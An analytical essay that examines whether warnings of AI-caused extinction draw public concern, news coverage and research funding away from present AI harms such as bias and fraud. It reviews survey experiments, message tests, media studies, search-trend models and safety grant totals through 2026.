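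People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophic ones, and that present harms were more likely. But they rated the impact of both about the same. This is strange if they took the statements literally, since a catastrophe for all humanity should be worse than biased software. Some may have read "significant" as "noticeable", or been unable to imagine the catastrophe.

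In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes extinction risk very seriously, noticed a related problem. He points out that the ratings show people think catastrophe is less likely, which doesn't obviously mean they are less concerned about it. He is less careful about the main result, which he calls "rather definitive". He also thinks the extinction headlines clearly increased concern about present harms, but the increase was clear in only one experiment, on one question, which Hoes and Gilardi later decided was ambiguous.

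### Did present harms seem less serious?

In May, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower than the control group did, which is the result that fits the title worst. After adjustment, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but there is no real difference between 0.051 and 0.049. The adjustment is meant to prevent researchers from reporting effects that don't exist. Hoes and Gilardi's main claim is that an effect does *not* exist, and a stricter threshold makes that conclusion easier to reach.

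The fall is also the kind critics would expect. Someone who has just read about human extinction might think biased hiring tools are as common as before but less serious by comparison. Hinton made much the same comparison when he ranked Gebru's concerns below his own.

In the June experiment, the rating rose by 0.11 instead of falling. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to +0.40, which excludes a drop as large as the one in May. But the two results are 0.53 points apart, which is more than chance would usually produce, so differences between the experiments may explain some of the gap. Half the May sample was British, while the June sample was entirely American. The British participants might have reacted differently, but the article doesn't give separate results for them. Also, in May each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while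 in June everybody rated all of them. Perhaps a full list of present harms reminded people how bad those harms are. A simple average of the May and June results is a fall of about 0.16 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

In the May experiment, the extinction headlines also made people rate present harms as more likely, by 0.36 points, although this result was far from significant after adjustment. If a person's concern is roughly the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its impact, the rise in rated likelihood and the fall in rated impact would nearly cancel out, so the headlines would have changed people's reasons for concern with little change in how concerned they were.

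Hoes and Gilardi are more careful in their results section than in their title. In the results, they write that they "do not find consistent evidence" that the warnings distract people from present harms. This is weaker than saying the warnings have no effect, because an experiment can miss an effect that is small or appears only in some groups. To show that an effect is negligible, researchers decide in advance the smallest fall in concern about present harms that would matter, then test whether the data rule out a fall that large or larger. The article contains no such test, but the data and code are in a public archive, so someone else could run one.

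In the University of Zurich's announcement of the results, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present problems. This cautious wording describes the data better than the title does, because it allows that such discussion could sometimes draw attention away from present problems.

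### What the experiments leave out

Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes. They asked people to rank the dangers and say whether they supported policies to govern AI, and gave them a petition for responsible AI development to sign. They also asked how important other problems in society were, which bears on the worry that concern about extinction from AI might distract people from pandemics or climate change. The article reports effects only on capability, likelihood and impact.

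The ranking would be a harder test than the ratings, because a participant can rate every danger nine out of ten but can rank only one first. A petition would be harder still, because signing it is an action. After reading about extinction, a person might stay just as worried about deepfakes but sign a petition about extinction instead of one about deepfakes, and ratings of concern can't detect that kind of distraction.

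The exposure was also small. Participants, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, read five headlines once. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples by gender and ideology, but people who answer surveys online may read more attentively than people scrolling past the same headlines on a phone. The headlines barely changed what participants thought about catastrophe itself. The increase was about 3% of the scale's range on the June ten-point scale and 6% or 7% on the five-point scales. A change that small could hardly displace much concern about other problems. People who have heard such warnings for years may have changed their priorities more, or may have stopped listening.

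The control group in Hoes and Gilardi's experiment read nothing, so the comparison shows the effect of adding five extinction headlines to what a person reads in a day. Critics who think attention is finite worry that such stories replace others. The closest test of that worry would compare people who read about extinction with people who read about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi had both groups and plot the average ratings of each, but they report numerical effects only for the extinction headlines.

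One reader who commented on Mowshowitz's post pointed out that the article does not establish that attention to present harms leaves concern about extinction intact, and there is no reason to assume that the effect is the same in both directions. Another commenter thought the result might hold only for people with a superficial interest in AI, because committed members of either camp can be very dismissive of the other. This is a good point, because the general public doesn't award grants or draft bills, and the people who do are more likely to belong to a camp.

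Public opinion may also have changed in the two years since the last of the three experiments. In June 2024, few people had heard of teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, and the break-in at Hugging Face was two years away.

At least one prominent critic, Arvind Narayanan, has nevertheless given up the distraction argument. Narayanan co-wrote one of the 2023 replies to the extinction statement. He responded to the Zurich article by saying that he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thinks the warnings have distracted neither individuals, whose opinions Hoes and Gilardi studied, nor the coalitions of advocates who influence policy. He also thinks the safety and ethics camps have often benefited from each other, although they were generally unwilling to work together. The experiments support him only on individual opinion.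 *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats the Zurich results as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open whether the warnings affect institutions, funding and regulation in this way.

### Which messages move people

If warnings of extinction were effective at raising public concern, campaigners would have a strong reason to use them instead of messages about jobs or fraud. Several researchers have tested which messages work, most of them in order to run better campaigns.

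*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, one for the campaign agency Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They believe AI could cause human extinction and say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious motive to make such warnings look bad.

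The study tested three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. A typical participant therefore saw each message three or four times, alongside different ones. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly, and it measures how much more compelling one message is than another as well as ranking them.

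Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups. It did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, where it came fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that safety campaigners should talk about jobs and children, and that the resulting demand for regulation would also help with catastrophic risks.

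They offer three psychological reasons for the result: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and remember information better when it relates to their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the message test can't show whether any of them is right. It also can't show that warnings of extinction have no effect, because when people have to choose between messages, something will always come last, even if every message would have affected them.

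Some of the theme scores depend on a few words. One mental-health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did badly enough to lower the whole theme's score. The other two mental-health messages averaged about zero, meaning people picked them as best and worst about equally often. With only three messages per theme, better wording might also have raised the score for existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues think the theme matters more than the wording. The messages about children, which all did well, support that view more than the mental-health messages do.

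People may also not act on the messages they say would move them. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The most compelling theme in the test might therefore lead to fewer letters to politicians than its score suggests.

A smaller project compared frightening and hopeful warnings about the same catastrophe. Johanna Roniger's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans that she ran for a master's dissertation at Oxford, with funding from Lightspeed Grants. Three groups each read a different version of an article about how advanced AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One version focused on the danger, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope. A control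 group read no article.

The frightening article raised people's estimate of the risk the most. On a seven-point scale, 9% of its readers called existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. But readers also found it less credible than the hopeful article, which reduced its effect. Readers of all three articles were more likely than the control group to support a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three groups were not statistically significant. The frightening article did the most to increase support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

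Such an agency could deal with present harms as well as catastrophic ones, so the experiment gives some support to the idea that the two concerns are complements. The support is indirect, because the results Roniger reports don't cover concern about bias or fraud. She also asks readers to interpret her work with caution, because it was her first study of this kind and she says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She wrote the articles herself to keep them comparable, but she agrees that they must have differed in more than their emotional tone.

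*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each participant read one story about AI risk and answered questions about their concern before and after. All the stories made readers more concerned, but those with identifiable victims increased concern more than statistics did. This could give campaigners on present harms an advantage, because they can point to real victims such as Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested, and campaigners on extinction can't yet do the same.

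### A book talk at Harvard

Extinction warnings persuade some audiences. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The moderator, Harvard physics teacher Greg Kestin, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Kestin and Soares measured the effect of their own event by surveying the audience before and after it, and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

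About 180 people attended, and 89 could be matched to both surveys. Kestin and Soares asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 29 gave a higher answer afterwards, 6 a lower one and 54 the same one. People who had heard only a little about the subject were the most likely to raise their estimate. Nine of these 15 did so and none lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered it.

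The attendees had chosen to come to an evening talk about a book with that title. Their average estimate before the talk was already three times the 16.2% average that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The survey had no comparison group, and although it was anonymous, some people may have given higher answers because they knew what the speaker hoped to hear.

Kestin and Soares also asked whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction "should be a global priority". Agreement rose from 93% before the talk to 96% afterwards. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement, while about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in a student survey the next year. None of these surveys included a question about which other priorities should move down the list to make room. The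 figures therefore make support look easier than it would be in practice, and they don't test Richards and colleagues' objection to the statement.

### Present harms as an introduction to catastrophe

In July and August 2026 the American research firm Engagious tried combining the two concerns in focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants listened to a script and turned a dial to show how they felt about each part. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) doesn't say how many people took part or who paid for the research. Its recommendations are for a campaign in favour of regulation.

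Engagious expected people to take catastrophic risks more seriously if a speaker first won their trust by talking about problems they already recognised, so the script began with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy. In the July sessions, it then cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, on the grounds that people who run AI companies ought to know how dangerous AI is. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

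For August, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of the break-in at Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious says that dangers which had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed real. But the firm also changed other parts of the script. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had been poorly received, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and it acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. Each session also had different people, and an unknown number of them, so nobody can say how much of the change came from the Hugging Face account.

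Even so, the finding complicates the distraction hypothesis, because it suggests that catastrophic warnings may persuade more people when present harms come first. A campaigner who cares only about extinction therefore has a reason to keep talking about jobs and children. But that campaigner would be using present harms as a means to an end, and so would choose the ones voters care about and might leave out harm to an unpopular minority. The complaint that Ball and Melanie Mitchell made about responsibility could also be made about the story of a model "escaping its sandbox".

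Participants in the July sessions also supported six measures, including government tests of AI systems and compulsory reporting of incidents, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. If that holds more widely, advocates don't need to frighten people about extinction to win support for such rules, and those who do are not obviously turning voters against rules that would help with present harms.

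### How people rank the dangers

Polls show that many people worry about what AI might do but don't see AI as a leading problem. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that respondents ranked AI low among important problems, behind war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. In various polls, including Seismic's, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI.

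Concern about loss of control thus looks as widespread as concern about jobs when people rate each danger separately. But when Trippenbach and colleagues made people choose between messages four months later, jobs came first and existential risk last. The questions were different, and losing control of AI need not mean extinction, but the contrast suggests that many people worry about distant dangers when asked about them, yet care more about immediate ones when they have to choose. If so, ratings like those in the Zurich experiments may not reliably show what people would give up to reduce a danger.

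*What's scaring people about AI*, by Travis M., describes a survey of 403 Americans in October 2025 for the website Clearer Thinking. Participants saw 16 possible concerns in random order and rated each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams, authoritarian control, job losses, concentration of power, autonomous weapons, the gradual handing over of control to AI, and ideological bias. Below the top three, most of the scores were so close that their exact order means little. The possible suffering of AI systems ranked last by a wide margin.

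Much of the 2023 quarrel was about extinction and discrimination, but neither was among the eight concerns that people in this survey rated highest. They were more worried about fake videos and fraudulent phone calls. Political views made no significant difference to how worried people were overall. Inequality and discrimination were the only two of the 16 concerns for which politics mattered, with conservatives slightly less concerned than progressives.

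*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reviews earlier polls of the American public, which had similar results. People were consistently more concerned than excited about AI, and their concerns included both job losses and existential threats. None of these polls can show what people would have worried about without the 2023 warnings, but they do show that more than two years later, extinction had not displaced fraud or fake videos as the public's top concerns.

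Experts don't divide neatly into two camps either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them which three of 24 kinds of risk they were most concerned would cause harm between 2025 and 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by centralisation of power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), and dangerous AI capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%. Several of these risks are already harming people and could also contribute to a catastrophe, so an expert who chose disinformation or cyberattacks may have been thinking of present harm, catastrophe or both.

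## News coverage and online searches

The Zurich experiments measured readers' concern, but attention to a subject can fall while concern holds steady, as happened with climate change during the pandemic. Losing news coverage of present harms would matter even if readers stayed just as concerned about them. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) point out in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* that journalists helped expose the Dutch child-benefit scandal and the problems with COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. If newspapers stop looking for such cases, people other than the victims may never learn of them.

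### Searches and followers in 2023

Swoboda and colleagues took their search trends from a late 2023 blog post by someone who works in AI governance and says he is closer to the safety camp than the ethics camp. He studied Google searches from January 2022 onwards for 14 topics: four subjects he counts as present harms, five critics such as Timnit Gebru, and five organisations such as the AI Now Institute.

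Searches for everything to do with AI rose in 2023, so he needed a way to separate the effect of the extinction debate from the effect of the boom. He assumed that interest in AI generally drives interest in both extinction and present harms, and that interest in extinction may also affect interest in present harms. If these relationships are straight lines, the model is:

*X* = *αG* + *v*

*Y* = *βX* + *γG* + *u*

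Here *G* is search interest in AI generally, *X* is search interest in extinction, and *Y* is search interest in one of the 14 topics. The terms *u* and *v* are everything else that affects the searches. He wanted to estimate *β*, which would be negative if interest in extinction draws people away from the topic.

Comparing weeks with the same *G* but different *X* gives the right answer only if *u* and *v* are independent. Otherwise the estimate is *β* plus an error of Cov(*u*, *v*)/Var(*v*), where Cov measures how far the two move together and Var measures how much *v* varies. The Biden administration issued an order covering bias and fraud at about the same time as the UK held its summit on catastrophic risk. The two events could have raised both kinds of search in the same week even if neither kind affected the other, and that would hide a diversion. Conversely, if copyright lawsuits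 made news after the spring's extinction stories had died down, the estimate would indicate a diversion that never took place.

The model also assumes that interest in extinction has no effect on interest in AI generally. If someone read the pause letter, searched for "artificial intelligence" and then came across algorithmic bias, the model would attribute their interest in bias to the AI boom rather than to the letter. It therefore excludes one of the main ways in which concern about extinction could increase concern about present harms, and its estimates may make the effect of the warnings look worse than it is.

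The table below shows some of his results. A standard deviation is the typical size of the swings in searches for a topic. The last column compares the months after the extinction debate took off with the months between ChatGPT's launch and that point.

| Search topic | Estimated effect of extinction interest (standard deviations) | 95% interval | Change after the debate took off |
|---|---|---|---|
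| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 | +0.5 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 | −0.16 to 0.30 | −0.5 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |
| Timnit Gebru | +0.2 | −0.04 to 0.37 | +0.1 |
| Meredith Whittaker | +0.1 | −0.06 to 0.35 | +0.6 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |

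He concludes that interest in extinction did not reduce interest in present harms, "with the possible exception of copyright issues". But his summary omits a second exception in his table, "AI ethics", for which the estimate is small but negative and the interval excludes zero.

Four of the 14 intervals exclude zero. Two are positive, for a critic and an advocacy group, and two are negative, both for subjects. The quarrel may have made the critics better known without getting more people to look up what they were worried about. Bender is the clearest case, since the pause letter cited her work and she attacked the letter within days. Algorithmic bias doesn't fit this pattern. Its estimate is positive, and its interval only just includes zero.

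Searches for copyright rose more than searches for any other topic on his list, and searches for AI ethics tied for second. These are also the only two topics whose intervals lie entirely below zero, so if the model is right, searches for both would have risen further without the extinction debate. He accepts that the debate could have diverted attention from a topic even if other causes made searches for it rise overall.

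As a check, he ran the model on prominent safety advocates, who should gain from interest in extinction. His estimate for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called in *Time* magazine that March for AI development to be shut down, was only +0.1, which he takes as mildly reassuring. But a method that barely detects a link between extinction and one of the best-known people warning of it could easily miss a link between extinction and algorithmic bias.

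He also counted Twitter followers. Ethics advocates gained followers at least as fast during and after the spring of 2023 as before, and Whittaker, Bender and Arvind Narayanan each had a sudden jump around then. This is good evidence that the extinction debate did not silence its critics. It is weaker evidence that the issues they work on kept the public's attention, because people may have followed them to watch the argument.

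He calls each of these measures weak on its own. They are also nearly three years old and may not describe 2026.

### What AI stories are about

Counting news stories is a more direct test of what editors do. The largest count that separates extinction from other risks is *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). It covers English-language articles about AI that outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. The language model GPT-4o identified 16,312 articles that described a negative effect of AI, then sorted the effects into categories. An article could fall into more than one category.

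| Type of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal (including job loss and political manipulation) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (including privacy and discrimination) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (including over-reliance and mental health) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (including child abuse material) | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Discrimination alone appeared in 13.0% of the articles, nearly twice as many as existential risk did. The existential risk category was fairly broad, since it included loss of control leading to war as well as the end of the human race. It accounted for about 1,180 articles, or just under 3% of the 42,853 the researchers started with.

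These shares are approximate. When the researchers checked the model against 1,060 effects that people had labelled, it put 14.6% of them in a plainly wrong category. The researchers could download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls. These problems could move the existential figure by a few points, but they are unlikely to bring it close to the figure for societal risks.

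Extinction did not dominate news coverage of AI's dangers, but critics could still be right that it displaced coverage of present harms. The published shares combine almost three years of articles, including more than a year before the pause letter, so an average of 13% for discrimination could hide a fall from 20% to 10%. The researchers recorded the date of each article, so somebody could calculate the shares month by month.

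Allaham and colleagues' six-country study covers the same period but uses different categories. It groups extinction with ordinary malfunctions under "AI system safety, failures, & limitations", a category that appeared in 20.0% of American articles on AI's negative effects. They found that within this category, left-leaning outlets wrote mostly about software that works badly, such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on mass harm and the loss of human control.

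The category for discrimination has a similar problem. It appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-leaning American outlets, a larger share than in any other group. But some of those articles complained that Google's Gemini had drawn the founding fathers as people of colour, or that chatbots were biased against conservatives. These complaints differ from the kinds of discrimination Buolamwini and Gebru had in mind, but a count of "discrimination" stories would still record them as attention to present harms.

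In *Disappointment or hype*, Vicsek and colleagues (2026) coded 208 articles published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* in the year before the generative AI boom. This coverage, a small baseline from before the warnings, emphasised everyday uses and current impacts over speculative futures. Coding the same newspapers in the same way for 2023 and 2026 would show whether that emphasis changed.

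Few studies of news coverage in 2025 compare attention to extinction with attention to present harms. The media-measurement firm Carma sorted 12,000 articles from that year by company and executive for *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*. Anthropic, which presents itself as the safety-minded company, got 4% of the coverage of AI companies, against 22% for OpenAI. These shares are a poor measure of attention to extinction, because Sam Altman of OpenAI also signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. In Denmark, the Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) classed 47% of 498 articles about AI in companies as positive.

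The Danish result is typical. Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 earlier studies and found that most coverage of AI was favourable and framed in economic terms, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. SAN's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* reports that news sites also tend to run much the same stories whenever a large company releases a model. If stories about wrongful arrests are losing space, stories about product launches are a more plausible cause than stories about extinction, because there are so many more of them.

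### Share and volume

A subject's share of coverage and the number of articles about it can move in opposite directions when total coverage grows or shrinks. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the European Parliament, Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues (2025) counted 293,729 mainstream articles about generative AI between January 2022 and July 2025. Outlets published fewer than 1,000 a month throughout 2022 and about twelve times as many by June 2023. By March 2025 the monthly volume had nearly halved.

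The twelvefold increase was for a month just after the Center for AI Safety's statement. The number of articles on present harms could have fallen by then only if their share of coverage had shrunk to less than a twelfth of its earlier level, and the content analyses don't suggest a drop that large. But ChatGPT was driving much of the growth, so present harms might have received even more coverage without the warnings.

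When total coverage shrinks, a subject can keep the same share of it and still get fewer articles. If deepfakes made up a tenth of the coverage in both June 2023 and March 2025, the number of stories about them would have nearly halved. An advocate who noticed the drop might blame the extinction debate, even though the cause was journalists' declining interest in generative AI as a whole.

Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues name five main themes in the mainstream articles, including corporate developments, regulation and ethics, and the economy, but not extinction. They mention extinction when describing sites that often spread false information. However, one of the pages they cite there comes from *The Nation*, a long-established American magazine, so their classification of sources looks imprecise.

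Their count also omits some of the best-documented present harms. Face-recognition software is not generative AI, so a story about an arrest like Robert Williams's wouldn't be counted. The chatbot boom could have pushed older kinds of AI out of the news even without talk of extinction. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) treats AI risks as a persistent topic in the *Wall Street Journal* from 2016 onwards, years before the boom, though it doesn't separate extinction from other risks.

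### September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation brought extinction far more attention than these averages suggest. His post passed 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Google searches for "will AI kill us all?" rose by more than 5,000% in September compared with August, as Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de IA?* reports from Google Trends. The article doesn't give the starting level, so the number of searches may still have been small.

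Nobody appears to have published a count of that month's stories by type of risk, so the only evidence is people's impressions. A church worship leader in Miami told his pastor that AI was "everywhere in the press now", according to the Hindustan Times' *America’s great AI freakout has begun*. In the same article, Nate Soares says his message "never broke containment until now". If he is right, the warnings of 2023 reached fewer people than their critics feared, and studies of that year are a poor guide to the effects of saturation coverage.

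A few of the anecdotes suggest that the alarm spread to more ordinary dangers. The chief executive of Ketryx, which sells compliance software to medical device makers, said about half his customers had raised worries about AI that week. In that business, an error could lead to an injection of the wrong drug. His staff decided to review all their risk-management systems. A manager at a cybersecurity company said his customers were now preparing to be hacked, which he attributed to both the Anthropic posts and the break-in at Hugging Face. Both firms sell protection against such risks, so they had reason to notice and mention their customers' fears.

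The warnings also prompted critics to publish. Within a week, Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that the choice between apocalypse and redemption requires people to ignore data centres and AI weapons. Her article covers present harms, but she might not have written it that week if Coxon had not spoken, so a careful count would record it under both extinction warnings and present harms. Axios adds that Americans were turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream subject.

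### The visibility gap

*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known academic argument that extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms. It describes a "visibility gap" between the real consequences of AI and speculative risks. It argues that the mainstream English-language media amplified warnings of catastrophe throughout 2023, and that governments then focused their discussions on them while well-documented harms got too little notice.

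Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed 167 research papers and found 14 kinds of risk and harm. Bias and discrimination came up especially often. The review shows that researchers had documented plenty of harm by 2023. It does not show that newspapers had ignored that harm, because Domínguez Hernández and colleagues say they did not analyse non-academic sources.

Experts were also making this complaint three years before the Center for AI Safety's statement. In the summer of 2020, Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022). The scholars felt that stories about superintelligence and miracle cures were distracting the public from what AI could do. This paper, too, reports what experts believed about the media, and the researchers say plainly that they did not study the stories themselves. If the experts were right, some of the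 distraction began before the statement.

Discrimination got nearly twice as much coverage as extinction, which counts against the strongest version of the claim that extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms. It doesn't refute the claim, because whether a harm gets too little coverage depends on the size of the harm as well as the number of articles. Someone who thinks extinction is a fantasy will find its 7% of the coverage far too much, while someone who puts the chance at one in ten may find it far too little.

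Testing for a gap in coverage would require a list of harms that doesn't depend on the news. Court filings and complaints to regulators would be better sources than the AI Incident Database alone, because many of the database's entries come from newspaper articles and it is likely to miss harms that no reporter noticed. Researchers could then check how many of the cases in those filings and complaints got any coverage, how prominent it was and how long it lasted.

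Researchers could test whether extinction warnings widen the gap in coverage by comparing cases that became public shortly before a surge of warnings with similar ones that became public shortly after. Coxon's warning appeared on 8 September 2026, a date unrelated to the timing of, for example, a court ruling on a wrongful arrest. If cases from the following fortnight got less coverage than cases from late August, the warnings probably drew coverage away from them, whereas more coverage would mean that the warnings helped. If the gap was just as wide in August, it must have some other cause, such as the press's long-standing preference for stories about products and profits.

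## Research funding and research topics

A grant has a recipient, an amount and a date, so if extinction warnings take money from work on present harms, the loss should be easier to trace than a newspaper story that never ran. The warnings could move research money in at least four ways:

- People who had never paid for AI research might start to.
- Foundations that already pay for work on present harms might pay for work on catastrophic risk instead.
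- Governments might change the topics on which they invite researchers to apply for grants.
- Researchers might leave fairness or accountability for safety because the grants and salaries are better there.

A new donor takes nothing from work on present harms unless the money would otherwise have gone there, but each of the other changes can, and one change can lead to another. Suppose a software millionaire reads about extinction and gives $10 million to a laboratory that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The gift itself takes no money from the Algorithmic Justice League. But if the laboratory then hires the League's best engineer at twice the salary, the League loses that engineer even though no donor has moved money away from it.

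### The large safety donors

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest compiled by the grantmaking platform Manifund, lists $409 million of AI safety grants from Coefficient in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026.

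The $409 million is the total of the grants publicly listed by two Coefficient funds, one for AI ($324.3 million) and one for global catastrophic risks ($85.0 million). The lists keep changing as Coefficient adds grants or revises their dates. In September 2026, the global catastrophic risks fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million within two weeks.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives different totals of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety research, security and "fieldbuilding" (work such as training people and starting organisations). These totals may exclude grants for AI policy. Coefficient expects to commit over $1 billion in the same categories in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Manifund points out that the public lists must be missing grants,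 since all the grants listed for the AI fund in 2025 add up to less than $351 million. The lists also omit a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment organisation.

Manifund's figures for the 13 funders in its table add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Some of this money is counted twice. For example, Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety, $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes its own grants. Manifund doesn't think such overlaps change the general picture.

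The purpose of all this money is harder to identify. The 2026 total includes an estimated $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by 1 November. Its "AI resilience" programme covers AI's effects on young people as well as biological threats and cyberattacks. If the foundation pays for a study of chatbots and teenagers, the money will count as AI safety funding even though it goes to a present harm. The Future of Life Institute, which funds online creators, now prioritises videos about companies racing to replace workers as well as videos about loss of control over AI.

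It isn't clear that public warnings brought in most of this money. Coefficient says it is speeding up because many experts now expect transformative AI sooner, models are improving quickly and AI companies' revenue is growing at an unprecedented rate. It also credits staff who had worked on these problems for many years, "well before the rest of the world caught up". Coefficient was therefore already persuaded when the warnings of 2023 appeared.

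Warnings of extinction are more likely to have influenced newer donors. On 14 September 2026, the German technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to a new AI safety fund. He did so six days after Jacob Coxon's warning, but the foundation behind the fund dates from 2023, so Coxon can hardly have inspired it, though earlier warnings might have. The fund also supports work on concentrated power and on AI's gradual effects on social behaviour, which many ethics researchers would consider part of their own field.

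Coefficient's giving to other causes partly shows whether AI safety grants take money from other work. Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, and Coefficient Giving (2026) reported that its total giving had risen by more than 50%, which implies an increase of at least $330 million. AI safety accounted for $183 million of that increase and biosecurity for $35 million. The remaining increase, over $100 million, went to everything else, though some of it may have gone to AI policy. Donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation gave more than $200 million of the year's total, over twice as much as before.

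In 2026 Coefficient is also giving much more to global health and farm animal welfare. GiveWell, a charity that looks for cost-effective ways to save lives, expects its grants to reach about $1 billion in 2026, up from $418 million in 2025, with help from a commitment involving Coefficient (*Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). Global health and farm animal welfare might have received even more if nobody at Coefficient worried about AI, but their existing funding has not been cut.

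Neither is a present harm of AI. Coefficient might have funded research on biased software if it had never worried about extinction, but probably not much, since its interest in AI grew out of concern about catastrophic risk.

### Humanity AI

The closest counterpart to these donors is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that pledged $500 million over five years in October 2025. Its members include the Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Mellon foundations. According to the MacArthur Foundation, the money is for work on democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security.

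The coalition announced its first pooled grants in May 2026. It gave $8 million to a first group of organisations and set aside $10 million for an open call, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). Timnit Gebru's institute DAIR, the AI Now Institute and seven others got $500,000 each. Another $3 million went to a project that will bring people together in libraries to discuss how their communities should use AI.

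Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, a tenth of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. Coefficient gave $10 million, the same amount as Humanity AI's entire open call, to help one mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, set up a safety institute. It approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation.

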